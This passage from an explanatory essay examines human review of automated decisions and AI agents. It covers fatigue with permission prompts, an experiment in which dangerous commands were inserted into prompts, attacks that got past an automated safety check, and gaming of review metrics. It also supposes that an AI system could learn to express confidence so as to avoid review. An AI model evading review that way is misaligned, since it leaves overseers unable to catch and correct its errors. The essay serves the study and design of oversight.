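Green would begin earlier, with the decision to use an algorithm at all. He would ban some uses outright and require agencies to justify the others in writing. He would give an algorithm a smaller role the less trustworthy it is and the more the decision depends on individual circumstances. An agency that wanted to rely on human review would first have to show that the review works, through laboratory experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who would do the job. None of the policies Green surveyed required such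 a test.

This proposal could expose an impossible review job before it harms anyone. If the benefit agency had tested its sign-off rule, it would have learned that its reviewers would miss nearly every error. Green proposes that the public or an elected body then approve the agency's report. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the City Council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

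The main difficulty is that approval can also become a formality. The agency would run the experiments and want them to succeed, and councillors may lack the time or expertise to challenge the results. A trial can't show what will happen if the caseload later doubles, which is partly why Green wants agencies to keep monitoring reviewers after launch. He acknowledges that involving the public properly is still an unsolved problem. Delay would also lead to more mistakes if the algorithm makes fewer than unaided clerks.

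### Selective review of AI agents

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions while its user works on something else. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who must repeatedly approve such actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). Amazon instead limits what each agent may do and holds the person who deployed it responsible.

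Brandwine was speaking from experience, but Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

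The testers stopped just six commands that the automated check had let through. If they had behaved the same way with the check running, requiring their approval as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and does not report how often the automated check blocked safe commands in this experiment. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. The result may not carry over to benefit decisions, because a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, but a wrong refusal may look normal until someone compares the payroll record with another source.

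People may review better when they get fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some users probably just preferred a different plan, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught, but a plan does give them something substantial to disagree with.

Amazon still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that, after outages, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes to its software, though it maintained that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. These reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, because an engineer who reviews a finished change makes one decision about the result of many actions. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

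*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or uncertain ones to people. It also recommends reserving some decisions entirely for people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

### When the software chooses the cases

Selective review depends on choosing the right cases, and often the software being reviewed chooses them. In the earlier example, the most doubtful 10% of cases contained half of the 20,000 errors, and reviewers caught 9,630 of them. Suppose the vendor then updates the software, and the new version assigns higher confidence to its wrong answers, so the 100,000 cases it sends to reviewers contain only 4,000 errors.

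The reviewers still catch 96% of the errors they see, but that is now only 3,852 errors. Their override rate falls from 9.6% to 3.9%, which looks like an improvement in the software, but wrong decisions that reach applicants rise from 10,370 to 16,148.

This could happen by accident, or because a vendor earns more when its software needs less supervision. US Bank did something similar on purpose when it limited its alerts to what its investigators could handle. An AI system might also learn to express confidence if developers train it to avoid having its decisions reviewed.

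Also reviewing a random sample of the cases the software did *not* flag would reveal the change. A 1% sample, or 9,000 cases, would contain about 100 errors before the update and about 160 after it. At 18 minutes per case, the reviews would take 2,700 hours, or 9% of the agency's review time. Someone other than the vendor should draw the sample from the complete list of decisions. Reviewers also need the original documents, since a summary written by the same software could leave out whatever the software missed.

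A second AI system could choose the cases instead, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that systems built on the same underlying model tend to share blind spots. A checker built on the same model as the first system may be confident about exactly the cases the first system got wrong.

### Defences against gaming a measure

Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* proposes general defences against gaming, such as using more than one measure, keeping measures secret, choosing some at random and deciding on some only after the work is done. Each can make review rules harder to game, though the evidence for most is thin.

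Using several measures helps most when gaming one makes another worse. The clerks told to override every fiftieth case scored well on all four indicators, but only 10% of their overrides were correct.

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) also advises organisations to track overrides alongside detected errors, appeals and audit findings. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations monitor and audit machine-learning systems, and found that few had evaluated their methods in realistic working conditions.

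Secrecy needs limits, because an agency has to know what the law requires of it. A regulator can publish the standard, such as a maximum share of wrong decisions, while keeping the test cases and dates secret. It can also change some tests each year and keep the rest, so that results remain comparable.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research shows how secret tests can distinguish real improvement from preparation for the test. Apollo gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past its automated check, and Anthropic strengthened the check. Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Anthropic could not have tuned the check to the second set, so the improvement was probably real.

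It also helps if the people who measure have no stake in the result, as the lower scores in the contractor's tests at American airports suggest. They also need evidence that the agency hasn't selected, because otherwise even a formally independent auditor can reach the conclusion the agency wants. In Wisconsin, federal officials also checked the state's findings, but the health department left verifying information out of the documents it made available to them.

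### What review costs and who is liable

Better rules can reduce the review time needed for each correction. Under the sign-off rule, the benefit agency spends about 26 hours of review for each error it catches. It spends about eight with the cap, and about three if it instead reviews the most doubtful 10% of cases. Some of the time saved could go toward a random sample and outside tests.

When a wrong decision gets through, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame because her name is in the log. She has a reason to read the file if she could be punished, but she has no more time to read it. If she is liable only for wrong approvals, she may reject anything doubtful, including correct decisions, and if she is liable only for wrong overrides, she is safest approving everything. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that the law already affects whether organisations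 keep people in automated systems, often with problematic results.

Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it should not be able to blame them for failing. Staff could still be held responsible, but Green would consider whether anyone could reasonably have done the job.

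Under this approach, a clerk would be at fault if she had 15 minutes and a payroll record with the wrong date of birth but approved the refusal in two seconds. If she had only 18 seconds to look for the mistake, the manager who set her workload would bear most of the responsibility. Similarly, once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems will have to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

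According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Vendors can benefit if a clerk's signature makes their software's mistake look like hers. DLA Piper recommends contracts that give the buyer logs, information about known failures and notice of changes to the software. Without these, an agency may be unable to show whether a wrong decision came from a new software version or from a clerk who ignored a warning.

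Fining the agency also has a drawback, because taxpayers bear the cost and the agency may have less money for review. Personal penalties for senior managers, like the one at US Bank, avoid this but can encourage managers to hide errors. The EDPS therefore recommends investigating the causes of a failure without looking for a scapegoat, and letting reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. A clerk who finds three cases of mistaken identity in one morning could then stop the software before it sends out hundreds more refusals.
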